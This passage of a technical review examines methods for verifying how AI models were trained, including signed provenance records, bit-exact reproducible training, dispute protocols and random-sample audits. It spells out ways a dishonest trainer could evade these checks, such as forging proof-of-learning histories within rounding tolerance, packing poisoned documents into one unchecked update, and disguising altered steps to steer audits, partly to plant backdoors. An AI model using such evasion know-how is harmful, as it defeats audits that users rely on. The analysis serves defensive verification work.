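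| Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision | The parent model and the rounding method |

Merging and quantization are usually the easiest to check because they don't involve any training. If a developer averages the toy weights 4 and 2.75, the result is 3.375, which rounds to 3. Anyone with the parents' weights can repeat both calculations. But the signatures on the parents don't cover the new files. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that people often use a compressed model under the original's name, which hides that it needs its own record.

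They also argue that in-toto and SLSA can't represent models with several parents, which seems too strong because an in-toto link can list any number of inputs. But developers still need a common way to label which input was the model being imitated and which was the data, and companies have to agree on what each will disclose to the next.

Tracing models back to their training data became urgent in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could produce a full list of those models because no software linked them to the dataset.

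Even with linked records, the signatures on the affected models would have remained valid, because finding a problem in the data doesn't invalidate a signature. Developers would need a way to revoke the old statements and notify everyone further down the chain. Safronov and colleagues leave this for future work.

### Where the chain breaks

When a company buys training data, the record often goes back only to the purchase. The supplier may change its cleaning methods without announcing a new version, and the change can enter the next training set unnoticed. The buyer can hash each delivery to check later that the data is the same as what arrived. To trace the data further back, the buyer needs a record from the supplier, who may have legal or commercial reasons not to provide one.

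Web data causes similar trouble if the record contains only addresses, because a page's owner can change its content at any time. Cesarano and Monperrus cite research that put the cost of poisoning a web-scale dataset at $60. In 2024, Google was still deciding how finely to record its datasets. The options ranged from a single address for the whole dataset to a cryptographic structure that would show whether a particular example was in the training data.

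Synthetic data is generated by another model, so a full record also includes that model, the prompts, the random seeds and the rules for filtering the answers. If the model runs on another company's servers, its name may not be enough to identify it. In a study that Cesarano and Monperrus cite, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months. A developer who wants a traceable dataset therefore has to save the answers, because it may not be able to generate them again. If someone later finds a backdoor in the generating model, a hash of the answers won't show whether the backdoor affected them.

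Finally, a long run produces too much data to store in full. For Open-1B, a copy of the weights and the two optimizer numbers for each weight takes up about 19 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Saving a copy after each of the 80,957 updates would take about 1.6 petabytes, while saving a checkpoint every 100 updates would take about 16 terabytes.

A trainer can delete most of the states but keep a hash of each one, and the hashes together would take up less than 3 megabytes. A verifier can't inspect a state from its hash, but she can recompute the state from an earlier checkpoint and check whether its hash matches.

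### Valid signatures on false records

With all these tools, a signed statement can still be false. The company behind the toy model could train on 4, 4 and 5, which also gives a final weight of 4, but sign a record that lists 4, 2 and 6. Every hash would match and every signature would be valid. An independent training service might detect that the job read different files, but the company can make its own service report anything.

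An early version of the SLSA provenance format made this dependence explicit by describing the builder as "trusted to have correctly performed the operation". Safronov and colleagues likewise warn that "trusted" in their system doesn't mean secure, because they assume that dataset providers and signers are trustworthy.

The Coalition for Secure AI relies on accountability. If a signer makes a false claim, users can stop trusting that signer, and the signature makes it hard for the signer to deny having made the claim. This is a reasonable way to discourage carelessness and some fraud, but it only works if somebody discovers the false claim. A hidden backdoor may never be found, and an attacker who has stolen a key or taken over a build service doesn't care about the owner's reputation.

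The last of these has already happened in software. In early 2026, attackers compromised the build process of LiteLLM, a software package for AI applications, and published a release that stole passwords and keys. Cesarano and Monperrus cite the attack as a case where malicious software can carry valid signatures because the legitimate build system produced it.

Software developers address this with reproducible builds. An independent party compiles the same source code in the same environment and compares the result with the published program. If a single bit differs, something is wrong. The comparison doesn't require trust in the original build system.

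Cesarano and Monperrus argue that a training run can't be checked by repeating it and comparing the weights. Small rounding differences grow over millions of updates, so the weights will differ even if nobody tampered with the run. In their view, SLSA and in-toto don't solve the problem, because the verifier then has to trust whoever signed the record.

They propose separating the training step, which nobody can repeat exactly, from the steps that anyone can. A verifier would rerun the data preparation, file format conversion and final compression, and compare hashes as with ordinary software. Only the training step would depend on a signed statement that the trainer followed an agreed procedure under controlled conditions. They also suggest checking whether a repeated run falls within the normal range of results, or having the hardware sign the statement, but note that neither method yet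 exists for the largest training runs.

Dividing the process is useful even if the training step stays hard to check. In the toy example, a verifier who has the raw data can confirm that removing 1,000 leaves 4, 2 and 6, so she no longer has to trust the data team about that step. However, Cesarano and Monperrus misleadingly describe what remains as a small residual. Training may be one step out of many, but it is where a saboteur can swap batches, alter the loss or edit the weights.

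Their claim that training is inherently unrepeatable is also too strong. The healthy machines in Ma and colleagues' experiments produced identical results, and Xia and colleagues' audit depends on exact agreement. If engineers can make large runs repeat bit for bit, a verifier can compare hashes for the training step as well.

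## Can a training run be repeated exactly?

Engineers can make a training run repeat bit for bit, at least for a small language model. Gensyn trained Open-1B so that other people could repeat any of its updates on different hardware and get exactly the same weights, but this made training several times slower. Ordinary training programs don't repeat exactly, even with the same code, data and seed.

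*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) argues that AI training should meet the same standard as a reproducible build. Releasing all the code, data and settings isn't enough, because the computing environment also affects the weights.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Chips store most numbers with a limited number of digits, in a format called floating point, and round the result of nearly every calculation. The order in which a chip adds numbers can therefore change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

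Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in the common 32-bit format. Adding them in that order gives about 0.200000003, but adding 0.2 before −0.1 gives about 0.200000018.

A GPU splits its sums among thousands of parallel threads. Different GPU models divide the work differently, so they add the same numbers in different orders. The order can also change between two runs on the same GPU, because delays in reading memory affect which threads finish first.

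Chips also differ in how they carry out a single operation, as Donaghy and colleagues explain:

- Some instructions multiply and add in one go and round once, while others round after each operation. With three digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0.0001 with one rounding and 0 with two.
- An ordinary processor divides directly, but NVIDIA's software may multiply by a rounded reciprocal instead. With three digits, 2 ÷ 3 gives 0.667, while 2 × 0.333 gives 0.666.
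- NVIDIA's GPUs normally keep extremely small numbers, while Apple's replace them with zero.
- Each type of chip has its own random-number generator, so the same seed can produce different numbers.

The same seed can produce different random numbers on different NVIDIA GPU models. Srivastava and colleagues tested five models and found that lists of up to 40,960 numbers were identical. When they generated one more number, the list from an older GPU no longer matched the others.

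The number of machines can also change which examples go into a batch. Suppose the data consists of items 1 to 8, each batch holds four, and the loading program gives each machine an equal block of the data. With two machines, the first batch contains items 1, 2, 5 and 6. With four machines, it contains 1, 3, 5 and 7.

### How far identical runs drift apart

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (October 2026) measured how these small differences affect a whole run in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They were studying jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. In short tests of post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, two runs with the same starting model and seed had the same loss for the first two steps and different losses from the third step on.

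The weights can differ even sooner. Chang and colleagues started three pretraining runs of a billion-parameter model from identical weights, using the same seed, code, settings and type of GPU. After one update, at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed between runs, by a few parts per million overall. After 100 updates, the difference had grown to about 2% of the size of the weights. The logged loss, which showed only four digits, first differed somewhere between steps 7 and 26.

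Chang and colleagues also repeated a complete run of 69,369 updates twice on the same type of GPU. The final weights of the two repeats were 93.5% as far apart as those of two runs with different seeds. The two models predicted held-out text about equally well, but after the same safety training they differed in which jailbreaks worked on them. Across 3,212 jailbreak prompts, their compliance rates had a correlation of 0.851, compared with 0.985 for models built on the same pretrained weights and 0.814 for models from different seeds.

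A verifier who repeats an ordinary run and compares the final weights therefore learns very little about whether the trainer was honest. Chang and colleagues had not switched on the settings that make training deterministic, so their results don't show that exact repetition is impossible.

### One machine or any machine

A deterministic program gives the same result every time it runs on the same machine with the same software. Bitwise reproducibility is stricter because it also requires the same bits on different hardware. Most machine-learning frameworks have a deterministic mode, but it doesn't make different chips produce the same result. Hatta cites guidance for PyTorch, a widely used framework, that a training run can be repeated exactly on one platform and software release, but generally not between an ordinary processor and a GPU.

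Srivastava and colleagues tested repeatability on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings. Results were repeatable on each GPU type, but the three types produced different models. An image classifier scored 89.9% on one, 90.2% on another and 90.7% on the third.

Determinism is enough for a verifier who has the same hardware as the trainer, as in Xia and colleagues' audits. If the trainer used a cluster of 48 expensive GPUs, few outsiders will have the same hardware. Bitwise reproducibility would let outsiders check part of the run on whatever machine they own.

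### How Open-1B repeats exactly

Open-1B, which Gensyn released in September 2026, relies on the RepOps library, short for "reproducible operators". The library works on ordinary processors and on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, and it always adds numbers in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the library, explains that each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum. A GPU can therefore compute many entries at once, as long as it adds the terms of each entry in the fixed order.

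RepOps handles the other differences between chips by making all chips follow the same rules. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, so every other chip has to do so too. The library also rounds after multiplying and again after adding.

RepOps computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the list, so the 5,000th number is the same whether one chip produces the whole list or a thousand chips share the work.

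The training data forms a single stream of text, cut into windows of 4,097 tokens. The seed and the list of data files fully determine this stream. The system assigns the windows to the GPUs in rotation only after this stream is set and cut. If the items in the earlier example were windows, the first batch would contain 1, 2, 3 and 4 with any number of machines.

Gensyn also had to fix the order in which the GPUs combine their gradients. The system adds the gradients from the eight GPUs in each machine in a set order, then combines the totals from the six machines in a set order. A single device can get the same result by computing each GPU's share in turn and adding the shares in the same order.

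At every step, the system hashed the batch, weights, optimizer memory and gradients, and it saved a full checkpoint every 100 steps. To check an update, an auditor loads the checkpoint before it, reconstructs the batch, repeats the calculation on one device and compares the hashes. A typical update took the cluster of H100 GPUs 28 seconds, so one H100 would need roughly 20 minutes. To check update 60,050, an auditor has to start at checkpoint 60,000 and repeat 50 updates, which would take about 17 hours on one H100 and longer on consumer hardware.

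### What exact repetition costs

Training Open-1B took 29.5 days on 48 H100 chips, including nearly two days lost to failures and engineering problems. In separate speed tests, ordinary PyTorch was 6.8 times as fast on one eight-GPU machine and 5.2 times as fast on six such machines. At that speed, PyTorch would have processed all 400 billion tokens in about four days.

These figures understate how much exact repetition slowed training. They leave out hashing, which took about six seconds per update. With hashing included, PyTorch was 6.7 times as fast as RepOps on six machines. Gensyn expects to remove most of the hashing time by computing the hashes on the GPUs. The figures also compare PyTorch using 16-bit floating point to a version of RepOps that does much of its arithmetic in 8-bit whole numbers. When both used 16-bit numbers, PyTorch was 12.2 times as fast on one machine and 8.8 times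 as fast on six.

Earlier tests had suggested a much smaller slowdown. Arun and colleagues found that RepOps took 67% longer than PyTorch to train a Llama model with about a billion parameters on a single A100 GPU, though 374% longer on the smaller T4. Those tests used 32-bit numbers, whereas developers usually train large models at lower precision to save time and memory.

Open-1B also has weaker benchmark results than OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, averaging 50.1 on ten standard tests compared with 61.5 for OLMo. However, OLMo had trained on ten times as much text, and Donaghy and colleagues say that slow training and limited resources kept them from using more. The 8-bit arithmetic also raised the final loss by about 0.2 compared with a 16-bit PyTorch version of Open-1B. Adding numbers in a fixed order shouldn't make a model worse, since any chip has to add them in some order.

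It is unclear how much exact repetition would slow the training of much larger models. With two machines, combining gradients in a fixed order took 1.13 times as long as the usual method, but with six it took 3.54 times as long. This is partly because the pairing method works best when the number of machines is a power of two. Developers of larger models also split individual layers between GPUs, which creates more sums whose order they would have to fix.

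### Can one hash prove the run?

A single hash for the whole run can't prove by itself that Gensyn followed its declared procedure, though Donaghy and colleagues write that it "definitively proves" this. The hash would cover a false update just as well as a true one, so it is convincing only if people repeat enough of the updates.

Repeating the whole run would take one H100 more than three and a half years at the original speed. Gensyn therefore wants many auditors to check different steps and together cover the run. This works only if at least one honest person checks each step and publishes any disagreement. Otherwise, a dishonest trainer could file false reports for the steps it altered. Even one unchecked step leaves a large gap, because all the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would fit in a single batch.

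The auditors also have to trust the software they use. If RepOps contained a backdoor like the one Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov hid in code that computes the loss, the original run and the repetition could both carry out the same malicious calculation and produce matching hashes.

Donaghy and colleagues call the RepOps library "proprietary", although they released the training code and the audit tool. If outsiders can't read the library's source code and build it themselves, they have to trust Gensyn's description of what it does. An independent program that followed the same rules for ordering and rounding would be a better check. If it produced the same bits, a hidden change in RepOps would be much less likely.

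Gensyn has a commercial interest in this work because, according to its *Verde* web page, it runs a market for computing power and needs a way to verify the work of untrusted suppliers. That commercial interest is a reason to want outside audits, which Open-1B's public checkpoints and data make possible.

### Copying another chip's rounding

Srivastava and colleagues found a way to get identical weights on different GPUs without fixing the order of every sum. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. Small differences between GPUs usually affect only the extra digits, so rounding removes them.

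This fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded numbers. In one of their examples, adding 10.02, about 13.163 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic gives either 23.3828125 or a number about two millionths higher, depending on the order. Rounding to 16 bits turns these into 23.375 and 23.390625, which makes the difference about 8,000 times larger.

The trainer therefore logs whether it rounded such values up or down, and the auditor copies the choice. But the auditor must not copy every choice. Suppose both sides round to whole numbers, and the trainer's GPU gets 22.999 while the auditor's gets 23.001. Both should end at 23, but if the auditor copied the trainer's choice to round up, it would get 24. The trainer therefore also logs that the auditor should ignore the direction unless the value is close to a halfway point.

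With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights when training an image classifier with 23 million parameters and when fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. For GPT-2, each step took the trainer 11 seconds instead of 8, and the auditor 13.5 seconds.

The main drawback is the size of the logs. The GPT-2 test needed about 20 megabytes for each step of 512 tokens. At the same rate, a log for 400 billion tokens would take up about 16 petabytes, and a larger model would need even more. The auditor had to correct only about 20 values per step, so nearly all of the log is unnecessary, but nobody knows in advance which values will need correcting. Arun and colleagues also object that the method assumes, without any guarantee, that differences between GPUs always stay within the extra digits.

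A dishonest trainer could log false rounding choices to steer the result. If the auditor's values are close to a halfway point n times, the trainer can choose among up to 2ⁿ models. All of them come from the declared data and code, so the trainer can't use this to add an arbitrary backdoor.

Srivastava and colleagues also expect the possible models to be very similar. In their tests, changing the GPU moved the weights less than 1% as far as changing the order of the data did. This is less reassuring for long pretraining runs, because Chang and colleagues found that tiny differences eventually made repeated runs diverge almost as much as runs with different seeds.

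### Finding the step in dispute

Suppose an auditor repeats a run of a million steps and gets a different final hash. The auditor could be lying or mistaken, so the mismatch alone doesn't show that the trainer cheated. A judge needs to settle the dispute without repeating the whole run.

Srivastava and colleagues use a binary search. Both sides keep a hash of the state at every checkpoint and agree on the starting state. If they saved a hash at every step, the judge compares the hashes for step 500,000. If these match, the judge looks in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Each round halves the stretch in dispute:

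rounds needed for N steps = log₂ N, rounded up

A million steps would take 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and Open-1B's 80,957 steps would take 17. In practice, the hashes form a Merkle tree, and each round moves one level down. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

The search ends with two neighbouring entries. The two sides agree on the earlier entry and disagree on the later one, so at least one side computed the step between the entries incorrectly. The judge repeats that step to find out who. This method requires honest parties to get identical results. If their GPUs rounded differently, the search might lead the judge to a harmless rounding difference.

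Hashing a large model after every step takes time, so the system in *Verde* starts with fewer checkpoints. In a dispute, both trainers send all their checkpoint hashes at once, repeat only the stretch where the hashes first differ, and save checkpoints closer together within it. With 100 checkpoints per round, a million steps would take three rounds instead of 20, and each trainer would repeat about 1% of the run.

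Verde then narrows the dispute to a single operation within the step. The third update of the toy run consists of three operations:

1. Subtract the data from the weight: 2 − 6 = −4.
2. Multiply by the learning rate: 0.5 × −4 = −2.
3. Subtract the result from the weight: 2 − (−2) = 4.

If one trainer reports a final weight of 5 but agrees on −4 and −2, the referee only has to compute the last subtraction. In a real model, the trainers hash the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the referee looks for the first mismatch. If the trainers disagree on an input, the referee can trace it to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation. The referee repeats the operation only if the trainers agree on its inputs but not on its output. According to Arun and colleagues, this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

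Verde guarantees the right result as long as at least one of the trainers is honest. If they all collude on the same false answer, Verde has no dispute to investigate. The client also has to pay at least two trainers to each complete the run, even if they never disagree.

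## Can a verifier check only some of the steps?

Repeating every update of a run takes about as much compute as training the model. A verifier can save most of that compute by repeating only a random sample of the updates. This works well against a trainer who cheats often, such as a provider who skips a tenth of the work, but poorly against someone who needs to alter only one update.

### Seal the record, then draw the steps

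A trainer who knows which updates the verifier will repeat can compute those correctly and cheat on the others. The draw therefore has to come after the trainer has committed to the whole record. In ReplayAudit, Xia and colleagues use this order:

1. The client and the provider publish a signed commitment to the specification and the dataset.
2. During training, the provider commits to a record of every step and saves a full checkpoint every few steps.
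3. After the last step, the provider seals the record by sending the auditor the last hash in the chain, the Merkle root of all the step records and the hash of the final weights. The auditor acknowledges the seal.
4. A random draw picks the steps to check.
5. For each of these steps, the provider hands over the checkpoint before it and the batches that followed. The auditor repeats the training from that checkpoint and compares the results with the record.

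Neither side should be able to influence the draw. The full design uses a public randomness beacon, a service that regularly publishes a fresh random number. The auditor takes the first number published after the seal and hashes it together with the last hash in the chain to seed the draw. The version Xia and colleagues tested took its random numbers from a local computer instead. That is enough for a client who does the audit, but it wouldn't convince a third party who trusts neither side.

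If the seed depended only on the record, the trainer could change a harmless detail, such as a salt, and recompute the hash until the draw missed every bad step. If one draw in 20 misses them all, this takes about 20 attempts, and each attempt takes almost no computation.

If the verifier chooses which steps to check during training, the trainer can save storage by deleting the checkpoints that aren't needed. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for scientists who check each other's models. It divides a run into segments of 50 steps. After each pass through the data, the trainer commits to the checkpoints from that pass and then learns which segments of the pass the verifier will check. This reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But the verifier checks only ten segments in total, so once all ten have been selected, the trainer can fake the rest of the run without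 risk, as the paper acknowledges. The verifier could avoid this flaw by selecting each segment independently with a fixed probability, because the trainer would then never know that the checks were over.

### How many steps are enough?

Suppose a run contains k bad steps and the verifier checks each step independently with probability p. A single bad step escapes with probability 1 − p. All k of them escape with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so

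P(the verifier catches at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

One bad step is enough to reject the run. The chances look like this:

| Bad steps | 1% of steps checked | 5% checked | 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the trainer cheats in a fixed share of the steps, the number of checks the verifier needs hardly depends on the length of the run. If a share f of the steps is bad, the probability that s random checks all miss them is at most (1 − f)ˢ. For a 95% chance of catching the trainer, whether the run has ten thousand steps or a million, 29 checks are enough if 10% of the steps are bad, and 299 are enough if 1% are.

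If only one step is bad, the chance of catching it equals the share of steps the verifier checks. She would have to check about 77,000 of Open-1B's 80,957 steps to have a 95% chance of catching a single bad one.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the formula with experiments on small models of up to 500,000 parameters. A dishonest trainer stopped early and filled the rest of the record with copies of the last real checkpoint. With ten checked segments, the formula predicts that at most 35% of such runs pass if the trainer faked a tenth of the steps, and 31% to 49% passed in the experiments. If the trainer faked three tenths, the formula predicts at most 3%, and 2% to 4% passed. The worst result came from an image classifier, where 22 of 45 runs passed. In 21 of those, none of the checked segments was fake. SciCheck also runs statistical tests on the reported gradients, but these barely distinguished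 the fake runs from honest ones.

The formula assumes that the verifier recognizes every bad step she checks. If she recognizes each one with only probability q, the chance of catching the trainer falls to 1 − (1 − pq)ᵏ. With exact comparison, q is practically 1, but a wide tolerance for rounding can make it much smaller.

The computation needed for a check also depends on how often the trainer saved checkpoints, because the verifier has to rerun training from the last checkpoint before the drawn step. With a checkpoint every 100 updates, as in Open-1B, checking one randomly drawn step means rerunning about 50 updates on average. Checking 1% of the steps one at a time would take about half as much computation as the original training.

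The verifier can instead pick whole intervals between checkpoints at random and repeat every step in them, so checking 1% of the intervals takes about 1% of the compute used for training. But k then counts bad intervals, so a trainer can lower the chance of being caught by grouping the bad steps together. If 300 bad steps fill three intervals of 100, a verifier who checks 1% of the intervals has a 3% chance of catching any of them, instead of 95%.

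### Proof-of-learning and the tolerance for rounding

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced the best-known scheme of this kind in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). It was meant to let a model's owner prove that they trained it, since a thief who copies the final weights does not have the training history. The trainer saves checkpoints and a list of the batches used between them. The verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints, starting with the intervals where the weights changed most, and measures how far the resulting weights are from the recorded ones. The scheme relies on the assumption that forging a history takes a thief at least as much work as honest training.

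Honest repetitions on ordinary hardware differ slightly because of rounding, so the verifier has to accept any distance below some tolerance. Chang and colleagues write each recorded checkpoint as

M(i+1) = M(i) + Δ(i) + z(i)

where Δ(i) is the change that training should produce and z(i) is a small error of limited size. In an honest run, z(i) comes from the hardware. A verifier who sees only the checkpoints can't tell whether it came from the hardware or from a trainer who chose it.

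In the toy run, a thief who has stolen the final weight, 4, could exploit a tolerance of 0.1 by recording the weights 0, 0.08, 0.16 and so on up to 4, and declaring a learning rate so small that real updates hardly move the weight. A verifier who repeats any of the 50 steps gets almost exactly the weight she started from. The next recorded weight is only 0.08 away, so she accepts the step, although no training took place.

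A forger can also choose the data to fit the checkpoints. In the toy run, training on the number 2b − a moves the weight from any value a to any value b. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues did the equivalent for real networks by adjusting training examples until an update on them produced a chosen checkpoint. Fang and colleagues published further attacks in 2023. Nguyen and colleagues note that forged records can pass the check while taking less computation than honest training. Chang and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet fixed this weakness.

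If a verifier checks the largest updates first, a forger who knows this can compute those updates honestly and fake the smaller ones.

These forgeries are harder in outsourced training, because the client fixes the data and the learning rate beforehand. The provider still has some freedom in choosing z(i). This freedom grows with the length of the interval, because small rounding differences build up as the verifier repeats more steps, and she needs a larger tolerance.

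Su and colleagues measured this effect with their own version of the proof-of-learning distance check. In their experiment, the provider added a malicious gradient to the normal one, as strong as the check would allow, to change the model's predictions on 100 chosen examples. The model had been nearly undecided about these examples, so a small push was enough. The attack changed this share of the predictions:

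| Model | 1 step between checkpoints | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text classifier) | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B (language model) | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 (image classifier) | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Nguyen and colleagues had a similar problem on a small scale. Their image classifier's training did not repeat exactly on a GPU, so they had to allow an error of up to 84% of the distance the weights moved in a segment. In one run, where the limit was 65%, a segment passed with an error of 58% even though the trainer had computed only 35 of its 50 steps.

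### OVIG compares gradients

ReplayAudit requires exact agreement instead of allowing a tolerance, so it needs matching hardware. OVIG, built by Su and colleagues, allows different hardware but uses a more sensitive measure than the distance between weights.

A committee member loads the provider's checkpoint from the start of an interval and repeats the updates on her own GPU. She then takes her weights and the provider's weights at the end of the interval, computes the gradient for each on the same batch, and compares the two gradients entry by entry.

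Su and colleagues ran the same training on ten types of GPU from NVIDIA and AMD to measure how much honest gradients differ. They recorded the size of the differences at 23 percentiles, from the smallest to the largest, and tripled these values to get the boundary used against attacks. The provider fails if the differences exceed the boundary at any percentile. Checking percentiles makes it harder to hide a large change in a few entries than checking a single overall distance would.

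The reason for comparing gradients is that they depend on how much a change in the weights matters to the loss. For a small change δ,

gradient at (W + δ) − gradient at W ≈ H · δ

where H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction around the weights W. A change in a direction where the loss curves sharply produces a large difference in the gradients, even if the weights have hardly moved.

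No attack that Su and colleagues tested passed this check. They altered 200 of 1,000 intervals in four ways: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing at lower precision, and slightly changing the input. The check found every altered interval in language, image-classification and image-generation models, and rejected no honest ones. They also tested the attack that had defeated the distance check. Without any check, the attack changed 86 of the 100 chosen predictions in Qwen3-4B. It changed none when the provider had to stay within OVIG's boundary, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints.

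The same formula suggests that a provider might evade the check by making a large change to the weights in a direction where the declared loss hardly curves, since the gradient would change little. A backdoor that reacts only to a trigger might be such a change if the trigger doesn't appear in the batch used for the comparison. The tests don't show how OVIG would do against a provider who searched for flat directions, because the provider in them pushed toward a chosen answer and adjusted only the strength of the push.

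Attacks on the optimizer's memory are outside OVIG's scope, but they can change later weights. In the version of the toy run with a running average m, the weight is 3 and m is −2 after two updates. If somebody changes m to −10, the weight and its gradient stay the same, but the next update takes the weight to 7 instead of 5. A verifier who starts from the altered state also gets 7. OVIG's procedure includes a consistency check on the optimizer's memory, but Su and colleagues don't claim that it stops such attacks.

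The reported 14.3% of extra computation comes from modeling a million-step run that adjusts only 25 million of Qwen3-4B's roughly 4 billion parameters. The provider saves a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, and a committee of five repeats 25 of the 500 intervals. Saving so few checkpoints reduces storage from about 91 terabytes to 46 gigabytes.

A boundary calibrated in one setting may not suit another. When Su and colleagues calibrated one on a mathematics dataset and applied it to general instructions, it rejected 1.1% of honest single-step intervals. At that rate, an honest provider would fail a 25-interval audit about a quarter of the time if the rejections were independent. The other changes of setting they tried caused far fewer false rejections.

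### Checking suspicious steps more often

ReplayAudit uses the training log to decide which steps to check. It scores each step by how much the loss changed and how far the weights moved, compared with typical values for the run. The auditor takes about 80% of the sample from the 15% of steps with the highest scores, and the rest from all the steps not yet drawn. The auditor still has to repeat a step before rejecting it, however high its score.

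In one test with 100 steps, the provider had quadrupled the learning rate in five of them. Two of those five were among the 15 suspicious steps. With a sample of 12, the auditor first draws 10 of the 15 suspicious steps, then 2 of the 90 steps not yet drawn. The chance of missing both altered steps in the first draw is 9.5%, and the chance of then missing all five in the second is 89%, so the auditor has an 8.5% chance of finding none of them. Without the scores, the auditor would need to sample 37 steps to do about as well.

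Xia and colleagues worked out the sample needed for a 90% chance of drawing a bad step in three cases, then measured how long audits of that size took:

| What the provider did | Bad steps in the suspicious group | Sample with scores | Sample without scores | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the learning rate in 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 12 | 37 | 49% less |
| Raised the learning rate in 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 6 | 20 | 67% less |
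| Skipped 5 updates | 0 of 5 | 46 | 37 | 38% more |

All the timings come from audits of one honest run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Xia and colleagues could choose the right sample sizes because they knew where the bad steps were. A real auditor wouldn't know this and so couldn't tell beforehand whether using the scores would save time or waste it.

The provider also writes the log that determines the scores, so it can make bad steps look ordinary and steer most of the checks to other steps. Ten checks drawn uniformly at random from a run of 200 steps have a 23% chance of including at least one of five bad steps. If all five look ordinary, choosing steps by score lowers that chance to about 5%. An auditor who expects the provider to disguise bad steps should therefore choose more of the sample uniformly at random.

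Xia and colleagues tested the whole procedure on a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it for 100 steps, with a false loss at step 19, a false report of how far the weights moved at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The random draw picked ten steps. The auditor accepted the first seven she checked, then rejected step 35, where the provider had reported that the weights did not move but repeating the step gave a movement of 0.085. By then she had repeated 34 steps in 145 seconds, while the training had taken 363 seconds. The audit stopped there, before reaching step 51. In separate checks of steps 19 and 51, the auditor's program rejected both.

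Most of the provider's extra running time comes from making the run repeatable. For 7-billion-parameter models, repeatability and record-keeping together added 13–50% to the running time, depending on the length of the texts. Hashing and committing to the record accounted for less than 1%.

### A fingerprint at every update

Training Witnesses, Liu and Sharma's system, does the checking on the trainer's own computer. It records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every update and repeats about 1% of the updates during the run. The outside verifier examines the resulting certificate without repeating any training.

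The fingerprint has to take little compute, because the system calculates it at every update. The system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with fewer columns and hashes the result. Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the fingerprint is 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂. A change to only one of them always changes the fingerprint. To keep it the same, somebody has to change both in the right proportion, for example by adding 0.8 to w₁ and subtracting 0.6 from w₂. In general, if the fingerprint keeps l numbers for each row of a matrix, a change to a row that leaves the fingerprint the same has to affect at least l + 1 weights in that row.

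Liu and Sharma tried to find such changes for a 100-million-parameter model. They edited the finished weights to alter the model's answers on some texts while keeping the fingerprint the same. Every altered model they report still failed the comparison, because limited numerical precision made the change detectable.

Checking 1% of updates made training a 2-billion-parameter model on two GPUs take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. This overhead is much lower than that of the exact repetition of Open-1B, but Liu and Sharma repeat updates on the hardware that trained the model, so they don't have to make different chips produce the same results.

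When the check runs on the trainer's own computer, a program there decides which updates to repeat and signs the results. The trainer must not be able to read the program's secret keys or change what it does. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program, scrambling its code so that it is hard to understand or alter, and they assume that nobody will break this protection. To test it, they gave an AI agent running Kimi K3 eight hours to produce a valid certificate for a model with undeclared training data, and the agent failed. This is weak evidence that the protection would hold against a state or company that could spend months on the task, and Liu and Sharma say that they did not carry out a full professional security audit.

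### What if only one step is bad?

Liu and Sharma report that their system detects meaningful amounts of poisoned data with near certainty while repeating only 1% of the updates. In these experiments they spread the altered data evenly over the run, so many updates were bad.

Their own theorem gives a very different result for a single update. It says that a run with k bad updates passes with probability at most εᵏ, where ε is never smaller than 1 − p. With p = 1% and k = 1, that bound is at least 99%. A swapped batch in one update would escape about 99% of the time, because the system detects the swap only if it repeats that update.

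Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor the models they tested. If the trainer puts each document into a different update, checking a random 1% of updates has a 92% chance of catching at least one poisoned update. If all 250 go into the same update, the chance falls to 1%.

The proven guarantee is weaker still if somebody changes only the weights, without changing the fingerprint. When the system repeats an update, it compares the optimizer's memory in full, but for the weights it compares only the fingerprint and one randomly chosen weight. If the change affected 1,000 of 2 billion weights, comparing that one weight would have a one in two million chance of finding it. A poisoned batch normally changes the optimizer's memory too, so repeating the update would reveal it.

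Liu and Sharma also argue that a cheating trainer can't keep retrying until a run passes, because at a 1% check rate this would take about 100 full training runs. That figure holds only if the trainer cheats in about 460 updates. With 300 bad updates it takes about 20 runs on average, and with one bad update the first run will probably pass.

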